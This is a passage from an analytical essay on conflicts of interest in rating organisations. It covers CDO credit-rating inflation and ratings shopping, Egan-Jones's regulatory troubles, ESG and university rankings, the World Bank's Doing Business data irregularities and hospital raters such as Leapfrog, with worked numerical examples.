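But a rise in ratings does not necessarily show bias, because S&P might have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) examined both agencies' switches and explained the optimism more favourably, arguing that issuers have more reason to share private information with an agency they have a contract with. Bonsall found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. He also found that, after switching, these agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid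 agencies.

Information alone does not easily explain the pattern in the fees, unless S&P learned the most about the issuers that paid the most. That is possible, since they were presumably the larger borrowers. Bonsall's results on default are more direct evidence about bias, because they compare ratings with what happened later. Both studies could be right. If S&P learned much more about issuers but also favoured them slightly, its ratings could have become more accurate overall while still being a little too high.

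### Ratings of mortgage-era securities

The evidence from CDOs is much less favourable to the agencies. Griffin and Tang obtained one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including its rating model's results. They measured the agency's adjustment to each CDO as the difference between the share it rated AAA and the share that qualified for AAA under the model.

According to the 2009 draft, 84 percent of the adjustments were upward, and on average they added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest increases. In the bottom fifth, 42.6 percent of the average deal qualified as AAA under the model, and the agency added another 26.8 points. In the top fifth, it added almost nothing. As a result, AAA tranches were similar in size even when the deals were quite different.

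Griffin and Tang found that the manager's experience, insurance and other protections for investors could not account for the adjustments. Analysts may also know things that a model leaves out, but if they had been using better information, the CDOs with large adjustments should have held up at least as well as the others. In the published version, Griffin and Tang (2012) report that these CDOs suffered more severe downgrades. They also found that before April 2007, 91.2 percent of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA. After correcting for both the adjustments and the looser default standard, they found that the average AAA tranche had the protection of a BBB one. In the draft, they valued the difference at about $94 million per CDO.

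This shows that ratings were inflated, but not that fees caused the inflation. A companion study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011), comes closer to showing that they did by comparing two departments of the same agency with different financial incentives. The ratings division graded new deals, and the surveillance department monitored existing ones. The ratings division made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs that benefited most from them were more likely to be downgraded later.

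Direct evidence of misconduct is thin by comparison. The SEC went through more than two million emails, and S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no sign of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. In 2009 Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct, apart from a few embarrassing messages, such as one from April 2007 in which an analyst wrote that a product "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But ratings can be biased without misconduct, and an analyst can resolve every doubtful assumption in the customer's favour without writing an incriminating email. More explicit cases have emerged since. SEC (2022) announced charges against S&P because its sales staff had repeatedly tried, over five days in August 2017, to pressure analysts who were rating a mortgage security.

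The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model, arguing that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, debt with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the debt roughly in order of risk, but not that AAA tranches were as safe as their rating implied.

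### When reputation keeps an agency honest

Agencies have long replied that inflating ratings would ruin them. They argue that investors who lose money on an AAA bond will ignore that agency's next AAA, and issuers will not pay for a rating that investors ignore, so an agency that inflated a rating to earn one fee would lose years of later fees.

Bolton and colleagues turned this argument into a calculation. In their model a good investment never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency's analysis is correct with probability *e*. If the analysis is unfavourable and the agency reports it honestly, it earns nothing, because the issuer refuses to buy the rating. If it reports a favourable rating instead, it earns a fee *f*. But should the investment default, investors realise that the agency lied, and it loses all its future profits, *R*. The agency therefore inflates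 when

*f* > *e* × *p* × *R*.

Here *e* × *p* is the chance of a default when the analysis was unfavourable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fee is $1 million, future profits are worth $10 million, the analysis is right 80 percent of the time, and bad investments default 25 percent of the time. The expected cost of lying is $2 million, which is more than the fee, so the agency tells the truth. If a housing boom then reduces the default rate of bad investments to 10 percent, the expected cost falls to $800,000, and the agency, with the same analysts, earns more by inflating the rating.

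A higher fee can also make it profitable for an agency to inflate a rating. In the model, some investors see through inflated ratings, while others take ratings at face value. As the number of trusting investors rises, an issuer can earn more from a good rating and the agency can charge more for it. Bolton and colleagues expect trusting investors to be more common in booms, when defaults are also rare. They show that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings large deals or keeps coming back, since losing that customer would cost it more.

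Reputation also restrains an agency only if it cares about the distant future. Moody's employees testified after the crisis that the company had changed once its shares were publicly traded, and that it had encouraged staff to focus on revenue and market share. In the testimony that Rajgopal cites, they said they had been "trading the firm's reputation for short term profits". In an earlier model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, which Bolton and colleagues discuss, an agency repeatedly builds a reputation through accurate ratings and then exploits it for profit.

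Bolton and colleagues assume in their model that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. This makes reputation look like a stronger check on agencies than it is. They acknowledge that real investors can rarely tell the difference, and an agency that expects to get away with blaming bad luck has less reason to fear for its reputation if it lies.

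### Ratings shopping among honest agencies

Published ratings can be too high even if no agency inflates its ratings. Suppose a bond deserves 70 points out of 100. Three agencies rate it independently, and each is equally likely to give it 60, 70 or 80. All three are unbiased, because each gives the right score on average. The issuer sees the three scores and pays only for the highest, so the other two are never published.

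There are 27 equally likely combinations of scores. At least one agency gives the bond 80 in 19 of them, the best score is 70 in another 7, and all three agencies give it 60 in only one. The average published score is

(19 × 80 + 7 × 70 + 1 × 60) ÷ 27 ≈ 76.7.

Honest agencies have produced ratings that are nearly seven points too high. An investor who knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies could subtract the excess, but investors usually do not know this. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, as saying in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market could not see which agencies had looked at a deal but not been hired.

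Issuers had been free to shop for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings went so wrong only in the 2000s. In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that this was because assets had become more complex. When an asset is simple, honest agencies rate it nearly the same, so issuers gain little by shopping. If the errors in the example were two points instead of ten, the average published score would be only 71.3. CDOs were complicated enough for honest analysts to disagree widely, which made shopping worthwhile.

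Shopping also weakens the case for competition among agencies. In the example, the average published score would be 74.4 with two agencies, so adding a third makes the problem worse. Bolton and colleagues similarly find that investors and issuers together can be better off with one agency than with two, even though two could supply more information.

The evidence on how much ratings shopping took place is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if other agencies had been less generous. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found instead that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. It also found that an agency adjusted its results upward when its competitor had more lenient assumptions. If so, the agencies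 were matching each other's generosity, and honest error played a smaller part than it does in the example. Defaults are probably the better test, since an agency decides when to downgrade and many CDO ratings fell further after January 2008.

### When investors want high ratings too

Conflicts of interest might remain even if investors paid for ratings, because some investors benefit from inflated ones. Regulators let insurers and banks hold less capital against highly rated debt. An investment manager who wants a high return without the extra capital would like a risky bond to have a safe rating, and might well pay an agency for that rating.

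Egan-Jones, a small agency, has long presented itself as the alternative to the issuer-pays model, and still states that investors are its main source of payment, unlike at other agencies. In a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade corporate bonds that offered a higher yield, as it would if it were catering to investment managers who wanted higher yields. An agency that was good at spotting underpriced bonds might also do this, so catering is a plausible explanation but not a proven one. Other ratings that investors buy can have a similar problem. Sridharan describes a rater of companies' environmental and social conduct that favoured firms with rising share prices, apparently because it also earned fees from investment indexes.

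Egan-Jones also has a poor regulatory record. SEC (2013) announced a settlement with the firm, which had falsely claimed in its application to rate asset-backed and government securities that it had rated such issuers since 1995. The SEC also found that the firm had broken conflict-of-interest rules. Egan-Jones lost its registration for both kinds of security but could reapply after eighteen months (Bond Case Briefs, *Ratings Firm Egan-Jones Sanctioned by SEC*, 2022). SEC (2022) charged that in 2019 the firm's founder, Sean Egan, took part in marketing to a client and let sales considerations influence him while helping to decide that client's rating. It also charged the firm with continuing to rate a company that supplied more than 10 percent of its revenue. Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to Investment Executive.

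These cases are weaker evidence against the user-pays model than they first appear. The client in the 2019 case was the organisation being rated, so the conflict was the familiar one between a rater and a customer it rates. The cases still show that a rater can call itself investor-paid and have customers it is afraid to lose.

Egan-Jones has since become a leading rater of private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds and other non-bank lenders and not traded on public markets. Bloomberg's *A New Ratings Game* (2025) reported that the firm rated more than 3,000 such investments in 2024 with about 20 analysts, or roughly three per analyst each week. Its former chief risk officer, Michael Brawer, alleges that it pressured analysts to change ratings to win clients, and is suing for wrongful dismissal. The firm denies his allegations, according to Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Whistleblower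 Builds Private-Credit Rater of His Own* (2025). Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that SEC enforcement lawyers were looking into whether commercial interests had improperly influenced the firm's ratings.

Regulators' doubts about Egan-Jones became public in 2026. In March the SEC refused to exempt the firm from the rule against rating a client that supplies 10 percent or more of an agency's revenue. Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reported that the firm had sought the exemption because one client had asked for an unusually large number of ratings. Bermuda's financial regulator removed Egan-Jones from its list of recognised agencies. In Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026), the firm said it hoped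 to resolve the matter. On 12 August the SEC declined to let the firm resume rating asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it expected to be able to address any concerns.

None of this shows that its private ratings are too high, but the concern extends beyond one firm. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a warning by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, that ratings of private loans may be "systemically" inflated. The article is listed in an annex published by the European Union's securities regulator (ESMA, 2026). Reputation should also be a weak check on inflated ratings in private credit, because the loans have no public market price and outsiders often cannot see the ratings.

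### How far the comparison with hospital badges holds

Bond issuers request their ratings and can go to another agency before a bad one is published. Healthgrades, U.S. News and Leapfrog grade hospitals without being asked. A hospital can only decline to buy a badge afterwards, and it cannot negotiate the assumptions behind its grade, as underwriters of collateralised debt obligations did with rating agencies. Badge sellers therefore have less reason to please any particular hospital.

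Agencies that rate organisations without being asked face a different temptation, which is to rate them harshly. In a model by Fulghieri and colleagues (2013), harsh unsolicited ratings let an agency charge higher fees, because issuers will pay to avoid them, and also make the agency look incorruptible to investors. A hospital rater could profit this way only if hospitals believed that buying a badge would improve their next grade, and U.S. News expressly denies that it does.

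A rater's pay depends more directly on the result when it sells badges than when it rates bonds. A credit rating agency collects its fee for a BBB rating as well as an AAA one, provided the issuer accepts it, and many issuers do because they can hardly sell bonds without a rating. A badge seller earns nothing from a hospital with a poor grade, so it has a stronger incentive to be generous. However, a hospital can afford to pay far less for a badge than a CDO's underwriter could for an AAA rating.

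A hospital has less power than an issuer to suppress a bad result. An issuer can block an unwelcome proposed rating, but Saint Anthony had to sue to keep its "C" from being published. Patients who look up the grades can find the bad ones, at least from raters that publish them. But most patients see only the advertisements, where a hospital can choose its best rating, as the issuer did in the shopping example. If five unbiased raters graded a hospital on the same scale, with errors of the same typical size, and it advertised only the highest score, that score would average 78.6 instead of the 70 it deserved. Real hospital raters measure different things, which gives a hospital even more chances to do well on one of them.

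A hospital rater's income is far less concentrated in a few clients than a credit rating agency's. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of subprime mortgage deals and 11 accounted for 92 percent of the CDOs built on them. An agency that offended one of those banks could lose a noticeable share of its income, whereas Leapfrog would lose very little if one hospital gave up its licence. Only a chain as large as the hypothetical one with fifty hospitals could exert similar pressure, and it would exceed the SEC's 10 percent limit if that rule applied to hospitals. We can therefore learn little about badges from CDOs, where a few banks bargained over each deal. S&P's switch in 1974 is a closer parallel because it involved many separate issuers.

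Hospital raters are much less likely than credit agencies to be caught giving inflated ratings. Anyone can count how many AAA bonds defaulted. In Elamin's model in *Believe Only What You See*, an agency whose ratings nobody can check never reveals what it knows, while even a small chance of verification is enough to keep a sufficiently patient agency honest. Bond prices can also expose a doubtful rating years before a default, and Piccolo and Shapiro (2022) argue in *Credit Ratings and Market Information* that this check is specific to markets for credit risk. A hospital's "A" has no comparable test. Some patients will die however good the hospital is, and a bad year may reflect sicker patients or chance, so a rater could give out too many awards for a decade without any event that proved it wrong.

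## Consulting, data and other sales to the organisations rated

Raters often sell other products to the organisations they rate. In 2014 Moody's earned $2.4 billion from ratings and $1.1 billion from a division that sells services for measuring and managing risk (Baghai and Becker 2018, *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*). Some of that $1.1 billion came from investors, but many large investors also issue bonds, so one company can use ratings, receive them and buy advice from the same agency.

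Hospital raters, a university ranking firm and the World Bank have also sold advice or data to those they rate. Unlike badge fees, these sales could either raise or lower a rating.

### Four ways that sales can distort a rating

Suppose the invented bakery rater starts selling a $2,000 course in kitchen hygiene. Selling the course could distort the rater's scores in four ways, each of which would require different evidence to detect.

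**Rewarding clients.** An inspector who knows that a bakery has booked the rater's course for next year may give it the benefit of the doubt. To detect this, a researcher could compare the bakery's score with one from a rater that sells it nothing, before and after the sale. If the bakery's score rises relative to the other rater's after the sale, while the city's bacteria counts for the bakery stay the same, the inspector may be favouring it.

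**Using a poor rating to sell advice.** The inspector marks down a bakery that has not taken the course, and a salesman calls the following week. Bakeries that took the course would then outscore the others, just as they would if the rater favoured its customers, so comparing the two groups' scores cannot distinguish the two practices. The city's counts could help distinguish them, because the other bakeries would be cleaner than their scores suggest. Sales records would also help if calls tend to follow low scores, and scores recover after a purchase even though the kitchen is no cleaner.

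**Teaching clients to score well without improving.** A course sold by the rater may teach bakers which trays the inspector swabs. The inspector then correctly reports that the trays are clean, even though the rest of the kitchen is dirty. The sign of this is that a bakery's score rises while swabs from surfaces the rater doesn't test show no change. An independent consultant could teach the same tricks, but would know less about the test than the rater does.

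A rater can design measures that its own products address. For example, a rater of bakeries might add ten points for keeping an electronic temperature log, then start selling the software. Every score would still follow from the formula, so checking individual scores would not reveal the conflict. A researcher would need to know whether the rater planned the product before it added the measure, whether a competitor's software earns the same ten points, and whether temperature logs make bread safer.

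The course might also lead to real improvements. A bakery that learns to clean its ovens deserves a higher score, so a study that finds higher scores among customers has to rule out such improvements before attributing the scores to bias by the rater.

### What hospital raters sell

Healthgrades sold packages that combined a badge licence with consulting. A hospital that loses its award may cancel a package like this entirely, so the rater could lose more than the badge fee. Packages also make badge fees harder to research, because a public hospital's accounts might show a single payment to Healthgrades without listing the fee separately.

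Premier's 100 Top Hospitals list has long scored hospitals on their costs and profit margin as well as on how their patients fare. Cutting costs is much of what a purchasing company like Premier promises, so the list appears to measure what Premier sells. Premier cannot have invented the financial measures to win customers, because they predate its involvement. But an earlier publisher, Truven, also sold data and advice to hospitals, so the dates don't rule out a commercial motive.

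U.S. News sells hospitals subscriptions to Hospital Data Insights, a database that includes ranking data it does not publish for patients. A hospital can use the database to find out where it lost points and how it compares with its competitors. The hospital might fix a dangerous surgical unit, or improve the way it records patients' illnesses so that the same results look better. The database is worth more when hospitals can't easily work out their own position from public information, so U.S. News gains from a complicated, frequently revised formula even if it favours no hospital. U.S. News also has good medical reasons to revise the formula, which makes this conflict hard to detect.

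Hospitals' purchases of advice and data from raters are about as hard to trace as their badge fees. The best evidence comes from other industries, and the first example is from a country that required raters to name their consulting clients.

### Consulting clients of Indian credit agencies

In May 2010 India's securities regulator ordered credit rating agencies to disclose, for every issuer, what share of its payments was for services other than ratings. Baghai and Becker used these disclosures to compare the ratings of companies that bought such services with those of companies that did not. Their data cover 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015, of which 473 bought non-rating services at some point. Three of the five agencies, including affiliates of Moody's and S&P, sold non-rating services such as risk management advice.

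Companies that bought services were rated about three notches higher on average, a notch being one step on the scale, such as from A to A+. Most of this difference arose because strong companies were more likely to be customers, not because of favouritism. Baghai and Becker therefore compared ratings of the same company in the same year by different agencies. A change in a company's finances should affect both agencies' ratings, even if the company bought advice from only one of them. The comparison also allowed for one agency being stricter than another in a given year.

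On average, an agency rated its consulting clients 0.3 notches higher than the other agencies did. The difference was about one notch among companies whose ratings disagreed and were close to an important threshold, such as the lowest grade that a mutual fund may hold. These companies had the most to gain from a small increase. But Baghai and Becker chose this group partly by its ratings, the outcome they were trying to explain, and they advise caution about the result.

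Clients that paid more also had higher ratings. Baghai and Becker write that doubling the fee goes with an extra 0.4 notches, but their own equation implies a smaller effect, because it uses the logarithm of one plus the fee in millions of rupees. The median client paid 0.52 million rupees, or roughly $7,600. For that client, doubling the fee corresponds to

0.404 × [ln(1 + 1.04) − ln(1 + 0.52)] ≈ 0.12 notches.

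Even for a client with an enormous bill, doubling it would correspond to less than 0.3.

Clients were about one percentage point more likely to default in the following year than other companies with the same rating, when the average chance of default for all companies was 3.8 percent. If clients' higher ratings were deserved, either because the agency learned good things about them while advising them or because the advice made them safer, they should have defaulted no more often than the others. The gap was 0.7 points among investment-grade companies and about 12 points among riskier ones, but fewer than 50 of the observations of riskier companies involved a client, so the second estimate is very uncertain.

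On their own, the default results could mean either that the agencies favoured clients or that they rated everyone else too harshly, perhaps to sell advice. The second explanation seems unlikely, because more than nine in ten of an agency's ratings would have to be too harsh, and those companies could take their business elsewhere.

A more serious possibility is that the rating came first, and companies prefer to buy advice from whichever agency already rates them most generously. As in ratings shopping, the highest of several honest ratings will usually be too high. Clients would then have higher ratings from the agency they paid, and would default more often than those ratings implied, even if the payments had no influence. Baghai and Becker found that payments in the previous year predicted a higher rating. This fits with the payments coming first, but ratings change slowly, so the company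 may already have had a generous rating when it paid.

Clients may also have learned to manipulate the agencies' models, and Baghai and Becker acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from favouritism in their data. One service that agencies sell could help clients learn to do this. For a fee, an agency will tell a company what rating it would receive after a hypothetical merger or share repurchase. According to a 2003 SEC report, the analysts who issue the ratings also do this work. Fitch began offering such a service in 2002, a year after its then chief executive, Robin Monro-Davies, said that the company had considered one and seen the danger, since it is harder to change your mind about a rating once you have promised it.

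These agencies knew the public could see who their clients were, so they may have been more careful than agencies that could keep their clients secret. The effect could therefore be smaller in the Indian data than elsewhere. It could also be larger, because the main comparison uses only companies with more than one rating, and these companies may be unusually keen to improve their ratings.

### ESG ratings after Moody's and S&P bought the raters

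A better test would start with a commercial tie that the rated company did not choose. Two acquisitions in 2019 nearly provided one. Moody's announced in April that it was buying a majority stake in Vigeo Eiris, and in November S&P acquired part of RobecoSAM. Both acquired businesses issued ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and earned their money mainly from investors. Thousands of companies that were already paying Moody's or S&P for credit ratings now had a commercial tie to an ESG rater without having bought anything from it.

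Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, tested whether these companies' ESG ratings rose. They measured each rating relative to the consensus of three other raters, Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics, and then compared credit-rating clients with non-clients before and after the acquisitions. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. If, to use invented numbers, clients' relative ratings rose from 0.10 to 0.25 while those of non-clients rose from 0.10 to 0.12, the estimated effect would be

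(0.25 − 0.10) − (0.12 − 0.10) = 0.13.

A general increase in generosity would raise both groups' ratings and cancel out.

The actual estimate was an increase of 0.134, based on more than 25,000 ratings. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, the investment firm Mirova's summary of the study, puts this at about 17 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the relative ratings vary. That is a modest change for any one company. The two groups' ratings had moved together before the acquisitions and diverged between 2019 and 2021. The increase was 0.214 for the third of clients with the closest credit-rating relationships and 0.108 for the third with the weakest.

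Clients and the agency both seem to have benefited. Clients whose ESG ratings rose more issued more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and companies with higher ESG ratings were more likely to have the same agency rate their new bonds. Li and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence for either explanation, that the parent company could have ordered its new subsidiary to please clients, or that the subsidiary's staff could have absorbed a culture of pleasing them.

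An innocent explanation is that Moody's and S&P shared what they knew about their clients. Credit analysts see unpublished information, some of which might justify a higher ESG rating. The effect was larger for companies that disclosed little about their ESG performance. In 2022, when the study was still a working paper, the researchers' university in Singapore reported their view that limited disclosure could make manipulation easier (SMU, 2022). But private information would also matter most for these companies, so the pattern fits either explanation.

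Later events are more useful for choosing between these explanations. Clients' ratings became less closely connected to later news about their ESG conduct, whereas better information should have made the ratings better predictors of that news. Higher ratings even predicted higher greenhouse gas emissions. The emissions result alone would prove little, because a company can treat its workers better while its factories emit more, but the two results together make it hard to believe that better information explains the ratings.

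The study's result could have another cause, even given the timing of the acquisitions. Companies that pay for credit ratings probably differ from those that do not, since they issue bonds and tend to be larger. If the new owners revised the ESG formulas in ways that happened to suit large borrowers, clients' ratings would have risen even if no one meant to please them. The stronger effect among the closest clients could have the same cause. Mirova reports that Li and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out other explanations and that no unbiased benchmark exists for ESG ratings.

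Commercial ties do not always seem to inflate ratings. *Navigating New Waters*, a 2025 working paper on the accounting firm Deloitte, found no sign that the firm gave higher ESG ratings to the companies it audited in China, and concluded that audit work and rating work benefited each other. Ties that involve no sale can also matter. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) found that companies received higher ratings from an ESG rater when the same large institution owned shares in both the company and the rater.

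### ESG raters that license stock indices

Some ESG raters also create stock indices, which are lists of companies and weights that an investment fund can copy. The fund manager usually pays for the index, and the rated company pays nothing. The conflict arises because an index licence typically costs more as the fund grows. Suhas Sridharan, one of the researchers who studied these raters, told Emory Business that the fee may triple if a fund grows from $1 billion to $3 billion. Investors put money into funds that have done well, so a rater that chooses companies for an index by their ESG ratings can earn more if companies with rising share prices also have high ratings.

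*ESG ratings of ESG index providers* (Agrawal, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared MSCI, which earned more than 60 percent of its operating revenue from indices, with Refinitiv, which earned less than 15 percent of its revenue that way. It used about 7,500 observations from 2012 to 2019 of 1,449 American companies that both firms rated. Both raters therefore had the same opportunity to notice if a company's share price rose because it was well run.

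MSCI gave companies with better stock returns higher ratings than Refinitiv did. The difference was concentrated among companies eligible for ESG indices, as one would expect if MSCI's index business were responsible. MSCI's ratings also rose when a company joined an ESG index and fell when it left, while Refinitiv's hardly moved, according to Mirova's *ESG Ratings of ESG Index Providers*. The size of the effect is less clear. Institutional Investor, describing an earlier draft of the paper, reported that MSCI's score was 31 percent higher for each standard deviation of stock return. That is suspiciously large if it refers to the whole score and not the gap between the two raters.

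MSCI might have known more, because choosing companies for an index requires research. The researchers tested this by checking whether changes in MSCI's ratings predicted regulatory penalties, the gender and racial diversity of boards, or exposure to climate risk. ProMarket reported that the changes predicted none of these, and that Refinitiv's ratings did not later catch up with MSCI's, as they might have if MSCI had spotted something early.

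These four outcomes cover only part of what MSCI tries to measure. MSCI's ratings are meant to show how well a company manages ESG risks that could hurt its finances. A company that manages them well might reasonably have a higher share price, so the ratings could legitimately follow stock returns. The researchers adjusted for differences in method and found the same pattern in tests within a single rater. But with only one rater of each type, any other difference between MSCI and Refinitiv could be mistaken for the effect of selling indices. MSCI did not respond to Institutional Investor's request for comment. Refinitiv's owner said it aims to help clients make decisions free from interference.

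The evidence from MSCI is therefore weaker than that from the 2019 acquisitions, where researchers could see ratings change after a new tie appeared.

### QS and Russian universities

University rankings depend partly on information that the universities supply, which gives a rater more chances to help a customer. QS, the British company that publishes the QS World University Rankings, also sells consulting, data and advertising to universities. Times Higher Education and U.S. News also sell advertising to universities, but Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Inside Higher Ed that QS was probably more exposed to conflicts of interest because more of its revenue came from universities.

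In *Does Conflict of Interest Distort Global University Rankings?*, Chirikov (2021) matched the QS positions of 28 Russian universities between 2016 and 2021 with their contracts for QS services. He used a difference-in-differences design to test whether universities that bought often from QS rose further than those that bought little or nothing, and compared the changes with the universities' results in the Times Higher Education rankings and with Russian national statistics.

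Frequent customers gained about 0.75 standard deviations over five years, or roughly 140 places, beyond what changes in the universities themselves could explain. Their scores for the ratio of staff to students rose by 0.9 standard deviations. The second result is more revealing because the ratio comes from counting staff and students, and national statistics provide a second count, much like the city's repeat count in the bakery example. If a university reports a better ratio to QS while the government's figures show no improvement, the two sets of figures were counted differently.

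It is harder to say whether QS or the universities were responsible. QS might have accepted generous figures from good customers without questioning them. Chirikov suggested an unconscious bias of this kind to The PIE News, comparing it with what researchers have found among auditors. Alternatively, universities might have learned from QS, through their contracts, which part-time teachers and researchers they could include. They would then have risen in the ranking without hiring anyone, even though QS applied its rules correctly.

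QS denies that buying its services improves a university's position and says that it keeps its rankings separate from its commercial work. If so, its staff did not knowingly reward customers, but customers could still have learned how to report their data in ways that raised their scores. Another objection is that the Russian government was paying selected universities to climb the international rankings during much of this period. These universities had reasons to hire researchers, report their data more carefully and buy help from QS. The comparison with Times Higher Education partly answers this objection, since real improvement should have raised a university in that ranking too. But the two rankings use different measures, and a university determined to rise in the QS rankings might have concentrated on the measures QS uses.

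With only 28 universities, a few unusual ones could also have changed the result a lot. All were in one country, where the government had made rankings a national goal. A gain of 140 places is too large to dismiss, but it would be unwise to expect QS's customers elsewhere to gain as much.

Advertising may have a similar association with rankings. IREG Observatory, which monitors university rankings, describes a study by Julien Jacqmin in which universities that advertised in Times Higher Education did better in its later rankings. The connection was stronger for some indicators, including citations, which count how often other researchers refer to a university's work. Times Higher Education takes citation counts from a database and has little room to adjust them in an advertiser's favour. This suggests that at least some of the advertisers were improving anyway.

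### The World Bank's *Doing Business* index

A rater's customers can also be governments. From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, which eventually ranked about 190 economies by how easily a company could, for example, register, get a building permit or enforce a contract. Politicians boasted about rising in the rankings and promised reforms that would improve their position. The Bank also sold governments advice on regulatory reform, including reforms that the index measured, so a government could pay the Bank for help in improving the ranking the Bank gave it.

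In 2020 the Bank suspended the index because of irregularities in its data, and that December it published corrections.

| Edition | Economy | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78 | 85 |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | 62 | 63 |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16 | 16 |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | 34 | 28 |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how the errors occurred. Its 2021 report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, drew on internal documents and interviews with staff. It described pressure on the team that produced the index from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, over China's position. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and China's support mattered. The staff considered several ways to raise China's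 score, such as including data from Hong Kong, before they changed some of the answers used to calculate it.

According to WilmerHale, the team altered data in the 2020 edition so that Saudi Arabia would replace Jordan as the most improved economy. Saudi Arabia was an important customer for the Bank's paid advice, and the investigators suggested this was one reason somebody at the Bank might have wanted to reward it. Its overall rank changed by only one place, but the title of top reformer is useful to a government.

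The Bank ended *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021, the same day it released the report. Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, rejected the conclusions about her conduct. In October 2021 the Fund's board said that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and it kept her in her post.

The investigation gives good evidence that staff changed data for reasons other than accuracy and felt pressure from above. It does not show that governments which bought advice generally received better ranks, because nobody compared those governments with others as Chirikov compared universities. In China's case the money at stake was capital for the Bank, so a complete ban on selling advice would not have removed the motive. Azerbaijan's published rank was worse than the correct one, so the change does not appear to have favoured Azerbaijan.

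The investigation also did not measure whether the Bank's advice raised countries' rankings without improving conditions for businesses. A government could follow the advice, shorten the official procedure for registering a company and rise in the rankings without any official altering the data, while businesses still waited months or paid bribes.

### Do better-run organisations simply buy more?

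In India, companies bought services alongside about 31 percent of AAA ratings but fewer than 1 percent of ratings below investment grade. Ratings accompanied by such purchases were three notches higher, but about 90 percent of that difference disappeared when Baghai and Becker compared different agencies' ratings of the same company. Simply comparing Premier's hospital customers with other hospitals would probably show a large difference too, and most of it might reflect which hospitals can afford advice.

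All four statistical studies deal with this by using other raters as a benchmark. A bank's quality is the same whichever agency rates it, so quality should not make one agency more generous than another. The researchers then checked the extra points against outside evidence. Clients that were better than other raters realised should have done better later, but Indian clients defaulted more often, ESG ratings became less informative about clients after the acquisitions, and MSCI's rating changes predicted none of the outcomes tested. Russia's national statistics did not account for the gains among QS's best customers. Good management is therefore a poor explanation for the remaining differences.

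Ambition is a better explanation. An organisation that wants a high score from one rater may buy its advice, study its formula and work on whatever it measures. Its score from that rater would then rise more than its scores from others, and its later results might be no better. This explanation fits the QS evidence especially well and could account for part of the Indian result. It fits the 2019 acquisitions less well, because companies had chosen their credit agencies before those agencies owned the ESG raters.

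Investors receive a less accurate rating whether the agency favours its client or the client exploits the agency's rating method, so Baghai and Becker consider the question of blame a distraction. The cause still matters to anyone who wants to fix the problem. Keeping analysts away from sales staff may stop them from favouring clients, but it won't stop clients from learning how the method works.

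## Dependence on the cooperation of the organisations rated

Leapfrog says it has never sold consulting to hospitals, but it depends on their answers to its survey. For a hospital that takes part, measures available only from the survey make up 35 percent of the grade, according to a trial court's order attached to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026). These measures include how a hospital makes sure that staff wash their hands and whether its software catches prescribing errors. If too many hospitals stop answering, Leapfrog has less to grade and sell, even if none of those hospitals ever paid it.

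### Pulled towards both leniency and harshness

If a hospital cared only about its grade, it would answer the survey when

grade if it answers − cost of answering > grade if it refuses.

A rater that wants more hospitals to answer its survey can shorten it, be generous to hospitals that answer, or be harsh to those that refuse. It might be generous by asking questions that most of the hospitals that answer can answer well, or by accepting their answers without checking. If a rater did all of this, its average grade might still be about right while every comparison between a hospital that answered and one that did not was wrong. Any rater that relies on a voluntary questionnaire has this problem, including those that grade AI developers.

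Overly generous grades are harder to detect than overly harsh ones, because a hospital with an undeserved "A" has no reason to sue. In spring 2025, no hospital that took Leapfrog's survey received an "F". Participants averaged 362 out of a possible 400 points on four of the survey's measures. Leapfrog's questions might be easy, or hospitals might have become good at what those measures cover. According to Leapfrog figures reported by WUSF, 90 percent of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard for electronic prescribing by 2025, up from 66 percent in 2018. But those figures come from the same survey, so they can't show which explanation is right. Leapfrog does fail some participants. WLRN's *43 Florida hospitals earn Leapfrog's straight-A recognition for patient safety* (2026) counted 35 "D"s and three "F"s across the country in autumn 2025, when Leapfrog no longer graded hospitals that skipped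 the survey.

### Is silence bad news?

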